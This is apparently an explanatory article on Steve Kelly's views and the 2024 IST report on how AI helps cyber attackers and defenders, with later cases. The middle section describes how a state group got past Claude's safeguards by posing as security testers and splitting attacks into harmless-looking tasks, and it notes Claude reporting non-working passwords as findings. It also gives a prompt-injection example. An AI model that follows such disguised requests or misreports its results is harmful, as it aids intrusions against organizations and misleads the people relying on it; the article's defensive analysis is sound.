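# Steve Kelly on AI-enabled cyber threats and AI for cyber defense

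## Who is Steve Kelly, and where has he set out his views on AI and cybersecurity?

Steve Kelly is an American cybersecurity specialist who worked for nearly 22 years in the cyber program of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). He served twice on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the US president, and in 2023 he joined the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank in the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of his work there concerns how artificial intelligence (AI) helps both people who break into computer systems and people who protect them. His main statement on the subject is *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, an October 2024 report by Tang, Saade and Kelly. It concludes that AI favors defenders in the near term. Kelly has also given a long podcast interview on the subject, taken part in several conferences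 and co-written another report, on the abuse of cloud services.

### From the FBI to a think tank

Kelly practiced as a registered professional engineer before he joined the FBI soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to his Institute for Security and Technology staff biography, *Steven M. Kelly*, he investigated cybercrime and counterintelligence cases and worked with companies and foreign partners, and his last role at the Bureau was Chief of Cyber Policy.

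Kelly first worked at the NSC from 2013 to 2015, when he helped develop Presidential Policy Directive 41, which sets out how federal agencies coordinate their response to a major cyber incident. He later returned as Special Assistant to the President and Senior Director for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technology. In that post he helped launch the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for internet-connected consumer devices, and chaired the government's vulnerabilities equities process.

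That process covers software flaws that a government agency has discovered and the software's maker does not know about. Officials from several departments decide whether to tell the maker, who can then fix the flaw, or to keep it secret for intelligence or law enforcement use. Secrecy preserves a way into an adversary's systems but leaves everyone who runs the software exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Kelly had therefore presided over decisions about discoveries that could serve either attack or defense, and most uses of AI in cybersecurity present the same difficulty.

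The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) made Kelly its first Chief Trust Officer in August 2023. He was hired to start a new effort on the trust, safety and security of AI, according to *IST announces Steve Kelly as its first Chief Trust Officer* (2023). Accounts of when he left the FBI differ slightly. *Minimizing Cyber Risks*, the page for his podcast interview with the McCrary Institute, a center at Auburn University where he is a senior fellow, gives 2022. Elsewhere, the McCrary Institute ties his retirement to his move to IST, which fits better with 22 years of service beginning after September 2001.

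Kelly's current title at IST is President, Technology and Strategic Stability. IST lists no duties for the post. Its biography of him covers only what he ran as Chief Trust Officer, which was its AI risk reduction initiative and a group of projects on trust and safety in technology.

### Some basic concepts

Kelly and his co-authors framed their question in terms of the offense-defense balance, or how far conditions in cyberspace favor attackers or defenders. The balance has no agreed unit of measurement. It depends on how hard it is to find a way in, how quickly owners repair flaws, and how skilled the people are that each side can hire, among other things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense and nine that it favors defense. Anyone who says that AI shifts the balance is adding up many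 separate effects, some of which help attackers and others defenders.

People usually start by assuming that attackers have the advantage. Practitioners call this the defender's dilemma, meaning that a defender must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. In land warfare, by contrast, an attacker ordinarily needs far greater numbers to take a fortified position. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone in the field accepts the saying. A common objection is that an intruder must avoid notice at every step, while the defender needs to detect only one step.

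Attackers often get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. Older flaws also matter because a fix protects only those who install it. Kelly has described a case in which most owners of Microsoft Exchange email servers had patched a flaw, but intruders kept using the machines that were still vulnerable.

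Two kinds of AI come up throughout the debate. A large language model is an AI system that learns from text and can write, summarize and produce computer code. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. For example, a language model can explain the results of a network scan to a person, while an agent can run the scan, read the results, choose the next step and take it. In late 2024 the three authors still treated malicious agents as something to watch, and Jennifer Tang said that, of the prospects on the list, they concerned her most.

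### What Kelly has said, and where

Not all of Kelly's public appearances for IST concern AI. The day after IST announced his appointment, he was due to join a panel on weaknesses in the food supply chain at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Heads to Vegas for “Hacker Summer Camp”* (2023). IST named other colleagues as speakers at DEF CON, the hacker convention held the same week. InfoconDB, a database of security conferences, has an entry for him, *Steve Kelly*, but it lists no talk titles.

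Kelly first discussed AI and cybersecurity at length in 2024, some months before the joint report, in an interview with Frank Cilluffo for the McCrary Institute's podcast *Cyber Focus*. Much of the interview dealt with the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider could try to enter an organization's systems. Kelly's example was the electricity grid. A few large power plants once fed a distribution network. Now home solar arrays, batteries, smart meters and wind farms connect to the grid and to the internet, and intruders could tamper with any of them to disrupt supply. The old protection was an air gap, meaning no connection between a sensitive network and the outside world. An air gap is very hard to maintain when the equipment sits in many places and its owners run it through the cloud.

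Kelly wanted owners to hide such devices from the public internet. Anyone can look for them with the search tool Shodan, and, in his words, "if it's discoverable, it will be exploited." For industrial machines too old to patch, he suggested placing a protective device between them and outside networks. He did not connect any of this to AI, but the joint report did, arguing that AI would make the search for exposed devices constant and nearly complete.

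When Cilluffo turned to AI, Kelly said he had heard people argue both that it would amplify the attacker's advantage and that it would shift the advantage to defenders. He said security teams are worn out by more alerts than they can read. But they know, or ought to know, what normal activity on their own network looks like, and an outsider does not. If AI could compare every alert with that normal activity and respond at any hour, the mass of data would become what Kelly called "the data advantage", and people could spend their time on decisions that need judgment.

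He credited the framing to friends and colleagues at Google and said he was borrowing liberally from it. He also posed it as a question. He raised the idea of a coalition for AI cyber defense to help less well-equipped organizations share the benefit, but then said he did not know how they could. He was more cautious about AI in police work, where a powerful search tool might turn up material outside the terms of a warrant.

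In August 2024 Kelly moderated a conversation with Harry Coker, then National Cyber Director, on the main stage at Black Hat, another Las Vegas security conference. The account in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST unveils new project, engages with White House at “Hacker Summer Camp”* (2024) mostly covers regulation and insurance, and the views in it are largely Coker's.

The joint report followed on October 10, and a month later its authors discussed it in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024). Speaking for himself, Kelly said defenders had the advantage in the "short- to mid-term", slightly longer than the report's "near term". He warned that organizations that failed to use what they knew about their own systems would soon fall behind sophisticated attackers. He was most surprised in the research by how much harder AI-made fakes had already made it to confirm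 that people are who they appear to be. He also said governments face the problem of keeping AI with national security uses away from hostile regimes without stifling the innovation that defenders rely on.

Kelly and Tiffany Saade published a second report through the Institute for Security and Technology, *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, on February 27, 2025. IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is computing power rented over the internet. Attackers use it to disguise where their traffic comes from. Kelly and Saade recommended ways for cloud providers to form a consortium to deter this abuse with the help of AI and federated learning, which lets several organizations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. The October report had briefly described the same idea as a future possibility.

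On May 1, 2025, Kelly joined a panel on phishing at the RSA Conference in San Francisco, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Taking the Fight Upstream* (2025). Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up information, money or access. The public abstract in RSA Conference's *Taking the Fight Upstream* argues that ordinary users are less and less able to defend themselves as AI-enhanced attacks increase, and raises the question of what technology providers could do before a message reaches them. The recording is available with a free membership. The panel was part of a joint project of IST and the World Economic Forum, and the World Economic Forum's *Rethinking cybersecurity* (2025) puts the cost of phishing and AI-driven scams at more than $1 trillion a year. Kelly had also argued for moving the burden away from users in the podcast, where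 he said that relying on buyers to change a device's password was "not a winning solution".

Kelly's talk *National Security & Defense* (2025), given for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, covered a wider range of topics. He mentioned operations in cyberspace only as one of several activities that AI was already transforming, and spent more time on military command. He feared that China's leaders, aware that their officers lack combat experience, might rely too heavily on AI when deciding how to fight. He also discussed AI loss of control, the risk that AI systems act outside set limits and people can no longer oversee or correct them. He drew on Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who sees the danger in systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Kelly himself conjectured that large groups of agents might behave in ways no single agent would, much as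 an ant colony does things no single ant can. He suggested this as a subject for research and cited no evidence. He returned to AI and cybersecurity in 2026.

### How the October 2024 report came about

Tang was IST's Associate for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies when the report appeared, and Saade was an adjunct fellow. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded the work through its Digital Futures Project.

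They began with published literature, including a study of possible futures by the Aspen Institute and IST's own earlier work on AI risk. Tang recalled that at the outset they could find nothing that directly addressed their question, which is why they decided to ask practitioners. They surveyed and interviewed established companies, startups, consultancies and threat researchers under the Chatham House rule, which allowed them to use the answers without saying who gave them. Each respondent faced four core questions:

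- How does your organization use AI for its own cybersecurity or its clients'?
- Do you see malicious actors' use of AI changing the threats you face?
- What do you expect of AI in cyber defense?
- What do you expect of AI in cyber offense?

The first question had follow-ups about particular tools and whether the organization's approach had changed over the past couple of years. Respondents' answers prompted the authors to return to the literature, where relevant studies had begun to appear, and then to conduct more interviews. Tang said the two bodies of evidence "validated one another".

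That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Tang and colleagues do not say how many people or organizations answered, how they chose them, or how the answers divided, so their statement that organizations "across the board" reported more AI-driven phishing could refer to six companies or sixty. The literature is also only partly independent of the survey answers. It includes university experiments and government assessments, but also figures from security vendors, the industry that supplied many of the respondents.

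Vendors have a stake in the answers. A company that sells AI security tools gains both when customers believe the tools work and when they believe attackers are using AI. Vendors might therefore overstate both effects, which could skew the final balance in either direction. The choice of respondents probably matters more. The authors do not list hospitals, schools or small utilities among the groups they approached, so the evidence on defense comes mostly from organizations with ample expertise.

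Respondents also had to infer what attackers were doing, whereas they could describe their own use of AI from experience. They could not tell from a fluent phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it, and they could not report intrusions they had not noticed.

Google contributed more than money to the work. The optimistic idea that Kelly had credited to Google colleagues in the podcast is close to the center of the report's argument. The authors cite a February 2024 Google paper on reversing the defender's dilemma, and they say one of their aims is to suggest how "the case for optimism can be realized". None of this shows that Google influenced the conclusion. The authors disclosed the funding and included a good deal of material that a sponsor selling AI products might not want published, such as one company's remark that some of its AI assistant's case summaries were "junk" and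 a Stanford experiment in which programmers with AI help often wrote less secure code.

Interviews like these are good evidence that a practice exists and of where it falls short. A few candid engineers are enough to establish that security companies were using language models to summarize cases in 2024 but did not yet trust the models to act alone. Determining whether attackers or defenders gained more would take data on outcomes, such as the rate of successful break-ins or the time taken to detect them, at comparable organizations with and without AI tools. The authors collected no such data, so their verdict in favor of defenders is a forecast based on their own judgment and that of the practitioners they consulted.

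## How does AI help attackers, according to Kelly and his co-authors?

Tang and colleagues concluded that AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster, on a larger scale and more thoroughly. They wrote that, as of October 2024, it was not yet producing new capabilities or outcomes. They describe how AI helps attackers choose a victim, deceive its staff, hide malicious software (malware) from security products, and work out what stolen files are worth. They proposed defenses against most of these threats and put a few that they considered less mature, including attacks run by AI agents, on a "watch list".

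### Sorting stolen data

Ransomware groups lock a victim's files, copy them, or both, and then demand money. Copying is now routine, and Microsoft reports large-scale data theft in 82% of ransomware incidents. After copying files, the groups have to find the few that matter.

Suppose a group has copied two terabytes from a manufacturer, or about two million one-megabyte files. One person spending a minute on each file, eight hours a day, would need more than eleven years to look through them. Without a language model, the group would search for obvious keywords, open files that looked promising and miss a great deal, especially in languages its members could not read. A model can translate and summarize the files in bulk, and pick out confidential contracts, medical records and accounts that indicate how much the company could pay. The group can then make a better-informed demand sooner and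 handle more victims at once, although the break-in itself is no easier. Saade told the Institute for Security and Technology that AI could help a gang choose which victims to pursue and negotiate with them.

Summaries also help an intruder who is still inside a network. A model can guess from a list of folders where the backups and access keys are. Tang and colleagues thought this would have greatly helped in the attacks that spread through SolarWinds, Kaseya and Microsoft products, where intruders could reach more systems than they had time to examine. They had little evidence that criminals already worked this way. The security company Intel 471 had seen one criminal claim to have searched stolen data with Llama, Meta's language model.

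Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and investigates their misuse, provides better evidence. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also describes a lone activist who combined stolen records with earlier leaks to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not indicate how common this use of AI is. They also do not show whether victims now pay larger ransoms, as Tang and colleagues predicted.

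Most of the recommended defenses are ordinary. Encryption can leave a thief with unreadable files, and "least privilege" means each employee can open only what their job requires. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The authors added a newer warning about the AI assistants that companies install to search their own records. An intruder who takes over an employee's account can ask the assistant where the valuable files are, so companies need to restrict what it can find for each user.

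### Phishing

Phishers used to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people and researching a few people carefully. With AI, both the research and the writing take much less work. Tang and colleagues cite an early case in which Microsoft observed an Iranian state-linked group using ChatGPT to write phishing emails, including one made to look like it came from an international development agency.

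Their evidence that AI had made phishing worse is weaker than it looks. They cite an experiment in which 4,600 people tried to tell AI-written text from human writing and were right 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Participants relied on clues such as grammar and mentions of family, which a model can easily imitate. This undermines the old advice to watch for clumsy writing. But the recipient of a phishing email has to judge whether the sender is honest, which is a different task from identifying AI-written text, since plenty of honest email is now written by AI too.

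The authors also cite growth figures from two security vendors. They present Zscaler's figure of 58% as growth in AI-enabled phishing in 2024, but Zscaler published it in April of that year, under a title that refers to phishing attacks in general. SlashNext reported that malicious emails had risen by over 4,000% since late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Neither figure establishes that AI caused the growth, and a vendor's count can also rise because the vendor has more customers or better detection. Phishing was increasing anyway, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) cites FBI data showing that it rose by over 200% between 2019 and 2023, and ChatGPT was available for little more than the last year of that period.

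Experiments that count clicks are more informative. In an earlier version of the same paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers divided 101 people among four kinds of email:

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated by AI | 54% |
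| AI with human help | 56% |

The human experts did as well as the AI, so the AI's advantage was its lower cost. The researchers' tool automatically gathered information about each person and wrote the email. The groups averaged only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the experts, but the gap between either and generic phishing was large.

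Microsoft gives the same rates, 54% and 12%, but may be citing this experiment, so its figures should not count as separate confirmation. *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (Microsoft, 2026) refers to a 450% increase in click rates. If that is the same comparison, the correct figure is 350%.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much bigger test, with 7,700 participants. Starting from an email address, the system looked up personal information and wrote a message to match. According to a summary by the security company Phishing Tackle, personalized messages nearly tripled the click rate and cost about three US cents each. At that price, an attacker could write to all 7,700 people for about $230.

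Attackers' use of AI has shifted away from phishing, at least on Anthropic's service. The company's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%, while the use of AI to identify accounts inside networks that attackers had already entered rose by 8.9%. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, and some phishers may have switched to other models.

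Tang and colleagues' main technical solution to phishing was to replace passwords and texted codes with cryptographic login keys. Under the FIDO2 standard, a phone or small physical device holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the website. The answer works only for the site where the owner registered the key, so a fake login page cannot collect anything useful. A texted code lacks this protection because the victim can type it into the fake page. Criminal businesses exploit that weakness, including Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that Microsoft says sent tens of millions of phishing emails.

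A login key that checks for the right website does not stop a victim from unknowingly approving an attacker's access while logging in at the genuine site. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 report abused a legitimate sign-in process for cloud email that makes this possible. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members worked on the 7,700-person study, advises organizations to assume that some accounts will be compromised and to limit the damage in advance.

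Stronger logins also create a problem for anyone who loses both phone and key. If a provider restores access to whoever answers a few security questions, attackers will target the recovery process, and AI can find many of the answers in social media and old data leaks. The authors suggested that the account owner could instead go in person to a motor vehicle office, post office, embassy or consulate. Staff would check the person's identity, and a secure recovery code would go directly to the service provider. Kelly told the Institute for Security and Technology that motor vehicle departments or post offices "might be part of the answer". The authors left the details to government agencies, industry and standards bodies.

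### Impersonation by voice and video

Kelly's first example of a fake that had surprised him was a video call. A finance worker at a multinational company received a message, apparently from its chief financial officer, asking him to join an urgent meeting. All the other participants were AI-generated likenesses of colleagues. The call settled any doubts he had, and he paid out more than $25 million. Most people would have considered it a good check to see and hear the people asking for the money.

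Such fakes, known as deepfakes, have become easy to make. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) says that 20 to 30 seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, compared with 150 in all of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Total reported losses had reached $897 million. The largest group of cases, which accounted for $401 million of that, used fake public figures to promote fraudulent investments, which does not give attackers access to a company's computer systems.

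An attempt on Ferrari failed because an executive asked a question that only the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, could answer. The callers had cloned Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. Answers to standard security questions are often online, but the answer to an improvised question may not be, so this case doesn't necessarily contradict Tang and colleagues' warning against relying on things a person knows.

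Kelly and his co-authors recommended countering deepfakes with watermarks in AI-generated media, records of a file's origin and edits, detection tools on major platforms, and public education. They conceded that skilled attackers can remove watermarks and that awareness alone does not make fakes easier to spot. These measures probably would not have stopped the $25 million payment. The worker was a real employee using his own access, so a better login key would not have helped either, unless the meeting had also required one. A rule that someone must confirm large transfers by calling a known number would have been more useful.

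### Reconnaissance

Reconnaissance is an attacker's research on a target's people, systems and weaknesses. Tang and colleagues had good evidence that attackers used AI to research organizations. OpenAI and Microsoft had reported in February 2024 that state-linked groups from China, Russia and North Korea were asking language models about companies, intelligence agencies, satellites and radar. A search engine could have answered many of these questions, though more slowly.

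The authors acknowledged that they had less evidence for their prediction that attackers would use AI to search constantly for exposed devices. Their one recent example is a campaign against ServiceNow, a business software platform. The passage they quote mentions "automated tools" but not AI, and attackers were scanning the internet automatically long before language models existed.

The evidence is stronger now. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose AI agents searched for exposed systems around the clock and used the results of each round to choose targets for the next. A criminal suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters data theft collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left inside. An ordinary scanning program did the search, so AI probably contributed more to building the operation and using what it found.

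Like Kelly in the podcast, the authors recommended keeping systems off the public internet where possible. They also wanted strict barriers between office networks and industrial equipment, and "zero trust" designs, which check every request, even those from inside the network. Anthropic likewise concluded that obscurity no longer protects anyone. But hiding other machines does little to prevent most of the ShinyHunters intrusions, because they began with stolen credentials, which work on services that have to be online for staff or customers.

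### Malware that rewrites itself

Traditional antivirus software recognizes malware by known patterns in its code. Polymorphic malware avoids this by changing its code each time it runs or spreads. The technique is older than language models, but they make it easier to produce many versions that look different and still work. In 2023 researchers at HYAS Labs demonstrated BlackMamba, a program that used a language model to rewrite its keystroke-recording component every time it ran. Tang and colleagues found no sign in public sources that attackers were widely using AI to generate malware.

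About a year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported AI-enabled malware in active operations, including tools that changed their behavior while running. Sandra Joyce, who heads the Google group, was a little more cautious in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, writing that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. By early 2026, AI-assisted preparation was common among the attackers Anthropic caught, and 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts had used AI for tasks such as writing malware.

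The Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to alter and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The agents did this on the attacker's side, so the malware did not need to rewrite itself as BlackMamba did. Defenders used to gain time whenever they published a new detection pattern, because the attacker had to pay people to develop a replacement. Anthropic says that attackers can now, "at least in theory", make new versions faster than defenders can respond.

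This mainly threatens defenses that depend on recognizing code. A program that steals passwords from a browser still has to read them, whatever its code looks like. Saade recommended in 2024 that defenders pay more attention to what software does.

### AI agents that run whole attacks

Tang and colleagues thought attackers could plausibly use agents to run an operation from start to finish with little or no human supervision, though they had no real case to report. One agent might research the target while another gathered the resources for the attack. They also imagined malicious agents training one another.

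Thirteen months later, Anthropic disclosed one in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the report, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defenses. Their system divided each attack into small jobs that seemed harmless on their own and gave them to separate agents. The agents mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they collected.

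Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, the agents spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided which data to take. Human supervision was reduced to a few decisions, which is close to what the authors had warned of.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions in the campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. The operators relied mainly on freely available security testing tools.

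Criminals were also giving AI more of the work. Earlier in 2025, a criminal had used Claude in an extortion scheme against at least 17 organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, but people still directed it closely. By September 2026, Anthropic had found states, criminals and individuals using agents to run attacks. In one ShinyHunters case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours. The lone activist who built the search engine targeted 42 organizations and got into at least 14.

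People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. In several of the most damaging break-ins, a person directed every step, so the AI's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to the harm. None of these cases clearly matches the idea of malicious agents training one another.

### Were there really no new capabilities?

Tang and colleagues' claim that AI had brought no new capabilities depends on a strict definition of "new." They did not count AI-driven scanning because a person could do the same work by hand. The same is true of most of what they knew about in 2024, and Google's later account of attackers moving beyond "productivity gains" implies a similar view of the earlier period. The $25 million video call fits less easily because, although the fraud was old, human impostors could not have appeared live on screen as the victim's own colleagues.

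Even the later cases mostly pass the authors' test. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and that the change was in cost. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack code that the company believes an attacker developed with AI, but skilled people have written such code for decades.

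A test that compares AI with the best human attackers doesn't measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. The activist may not have invented a new kind of attack, but a campaign on that scale would previously have taken a team. In 2024 the authors thought that only the most sophisticated state groups were likely keeping pace with defenders' use of AI. But two of the operators in the Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic exposed in 2026 were undergraduates.

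## Why did Kelly and his co-authors expect AI to favor defenders?

Tang and colleagues expected AI to favor defenders because defenders have more useful data and would have the best tools first. Their argument has three premises:

- AI works better when it has more relevant data.
- Defenders have more data about their own systems than attackers do.
- Western governments and technology companies, and those of like-minded countries, get new AI capabilities before their adversaries.

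Kelly and his co-authors concluded that AI would give defenders the advantage in the near term. They used "home-field advantage" for a defender's better knowledge of its own software and networks. A software maker has its own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and a company that runs a network knows how its machines connect and what its staff usually do. They also included in this advantage the security vendors that were building AI into their products. The first-mover advantage comes from having and using a new AI capability before the other side does.

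Kelly made the argument more briefly in his November 2024 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, saying that AI is "fundamentally data-driven, and defenders typically have the data advantage". He told organizations that neglected their data not to take "false comfort" from his forecast that AI would favor defenders in the "short- to mid-term". He expected an arms race in which private companies would do most of the innovating, unlike in military technology. He also said that cybersecurity was no longer "do it yourself" and that organizations of every size could choose among capable providers.

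That advice follows from the argument, since network records are of little use to a company with nobody to analyze them. Security vendors would also want him to give it, and he based it partly on conversations with them.

The conclusion therefore applies mainly to organizations that can use what they know. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that many defenders were "drowning in data" or lacked the money and incentive to do better. They thought the longer-term outlook might be "dismal" for poorly defended organizations.

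### Writing and repairing software

Kelly and his co-authors predicted that AI would make software "vastly more secure". They pointed out that Windows 11 has about 50 million lines of code. A person who reviewed 1,000 lines every working day would need about 200 years to read it all. AI can check far more code for flaws than people can, and can suggest repairs.

AI can also help with fuzz testing, or fuzzing, which means feeding a program random inputs to make it crash. A crash may reveal a flaw that an attacker could use. Someone first has to write a short piece of code that passes the inputs to a particular part of the program. Google has run a fuzzing service for open-source software since 2016, and its security team found that language models could write this code, which let fuzzing test more of each program. Kelly and his co-authors thought this would be especially useful for neglected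 open-source libraries that other products depend on.

A third use is rewriting old programs in safer languages. In C and C++, programmers can easily make mistakes that let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, and attackers often exploit these mistakes. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them, but hundreds of programmers might need years to convert an operating system. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, had started an effort to automate the work. Researchers tested five language models on real code and found that the models could translate some of it into Rust, with "room for improvement". This use clearly favors defenders, since attackers gain nothing from making someone else's program safer.

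AI can also add flaws to code. In the Stanford experiment, programmers with AI help did worse on security in four of five tasks. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found that programmers had more trouble finding mistakes in code from GitHub's Copilot assistant than in their own. Both studies used models from 2022 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how often current models make mistakes, but programmers may well still find it hard to check code they did not write. Tang and colleagues thought AI's repairs might far outweigh the flaws it introduced, but they called for more research.

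Kelly and his co-authors recommended using AI first for work where mistakes do little harm. If a model writes a bad fuzz test, the company loses only the test, but a mistake in a firewall or the core of an operating system could expose everything that code protects. One respondent advised against using AI-written code in such places and wanted a way to trace which code came from a model.

### Security operations centers

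A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its most junior analysts look at alerts first and decide which ones deserve investigation. An AI assistant can gather the records related to an alert, summarize them and point out suspicious code. Analysts can also ask it questions in plain language, such as which accounts logged in from a new country last night. Previously they had to write such questions in SQL, a database language that some reportedly did not know. Kelly and his co-authors also suggested using AI to search a company's network for unpatched computers and for devices that staff had connected without permission.

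The tools were uneven in 2024. One company called some of its new assistant's summaries "junk" and others "fantastic". An analyst who relies on a junk summary could dismiss a real attack. The company let its model pass information between fixed steps but did not let it decide what to do next. Tang and colleagues thought a fully automated analyst was still a few years away and advised companies to keep people in charge of difficult decisions.

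They also told companies to protect the models themselves. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data or hide instructions in material the model reads (prompt injection). For example, an email could contain text telling an AI assistant to treat the sender as safe. Kelly and his co-authors recommended controls on training data and simulated attacks on the company's own AI systems. They cited a finding that AI models face more than 30 kinds of attack, but it comes from a RAND study of model theft, which concerns AI developers more than companies using an assistant.

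Prompt injection also complicates the premise about data. Defenders have more records than attackers, but attackers wrote some of those records. An AI assistant that reads every email and log entry will also read any instructions an intruder has put in them.

### DARPA's contests

Finding vulnerabilities is a hard case for the argument that AI favors defenders, because both sides want the same information. Tang and colleagues wrote, "The tools are the same. The ends are different," and left open which side would be faster. Open-source software is a harder case because attackers can read the code as easily as its owners can. But defenders can start earlier, and they can change the official version.

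In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organizers planted most of the flaws. DARPA (2024) reported the semifinal results, and its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the figures for the final. Carney, the program manager, gave the 2024 total of planted flaws and average repair time in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

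| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Tang and colleagues cited the 2024 result and counted a zero-day among the 22 flaws, but DARPA lists the zero-day separately, as a real bug in the database program SQLite3.

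The systems improved much more at finding flaws than at repairing the ones they found, although the two rounds are only roughly comparable because they used different software. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The teams produced patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs, and for none of the six in C programs. Each successful task cost about $152 on average.

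A patch can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave two fairly simple AI agents the final's 63 planted flaws, along with an input that triggered each one. One agent's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. They rejected 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches stopped an infinite loop by limiting the number of repeats, without fixing the cause. Another prevented a crash but changed the colors at the edges of images.

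The agents used a model from early 2025, so newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Running both agents cost about $340, but checking their patches took two person-weeks, which would cost far more at an ordinary programmer's salary.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so the partners' head start would be limited.

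According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. These repairs were much slower. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the company's public count at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The latest count comes from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) updates.

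| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The May figure made the program look worse than it was. Maintainers had received many of the reports only recently, and the industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also said it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers hadn't announced. The patch rate was higher for serious flaws, at 14% (75 of 530). But Anthropic acknowledged that the low numbers also reflected "a genuine problem", because it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

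The November count shows that lack of time was only part of the explanation. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, 967 of those 1,596 reports, or 61%, still had no known fix more than five months later. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without first having a person check them, so some were probably false alarms or duplicates that needed no fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower total of 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only the entries Anthropic's detailed ledger marks as fixed, while the dashboard's 629 includes every fix Anthropic knows maintainers have released. Neither number includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, so both understate what the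 project achieved.

VulnCheck also found that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 publicly listed vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the discoveries mattered less than Anthropic had suggested. But one would also expect few attacks if defenders found the flaws first, and the list excludes flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company had released too little detail for outsiders to judge.

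### The work of checking reports

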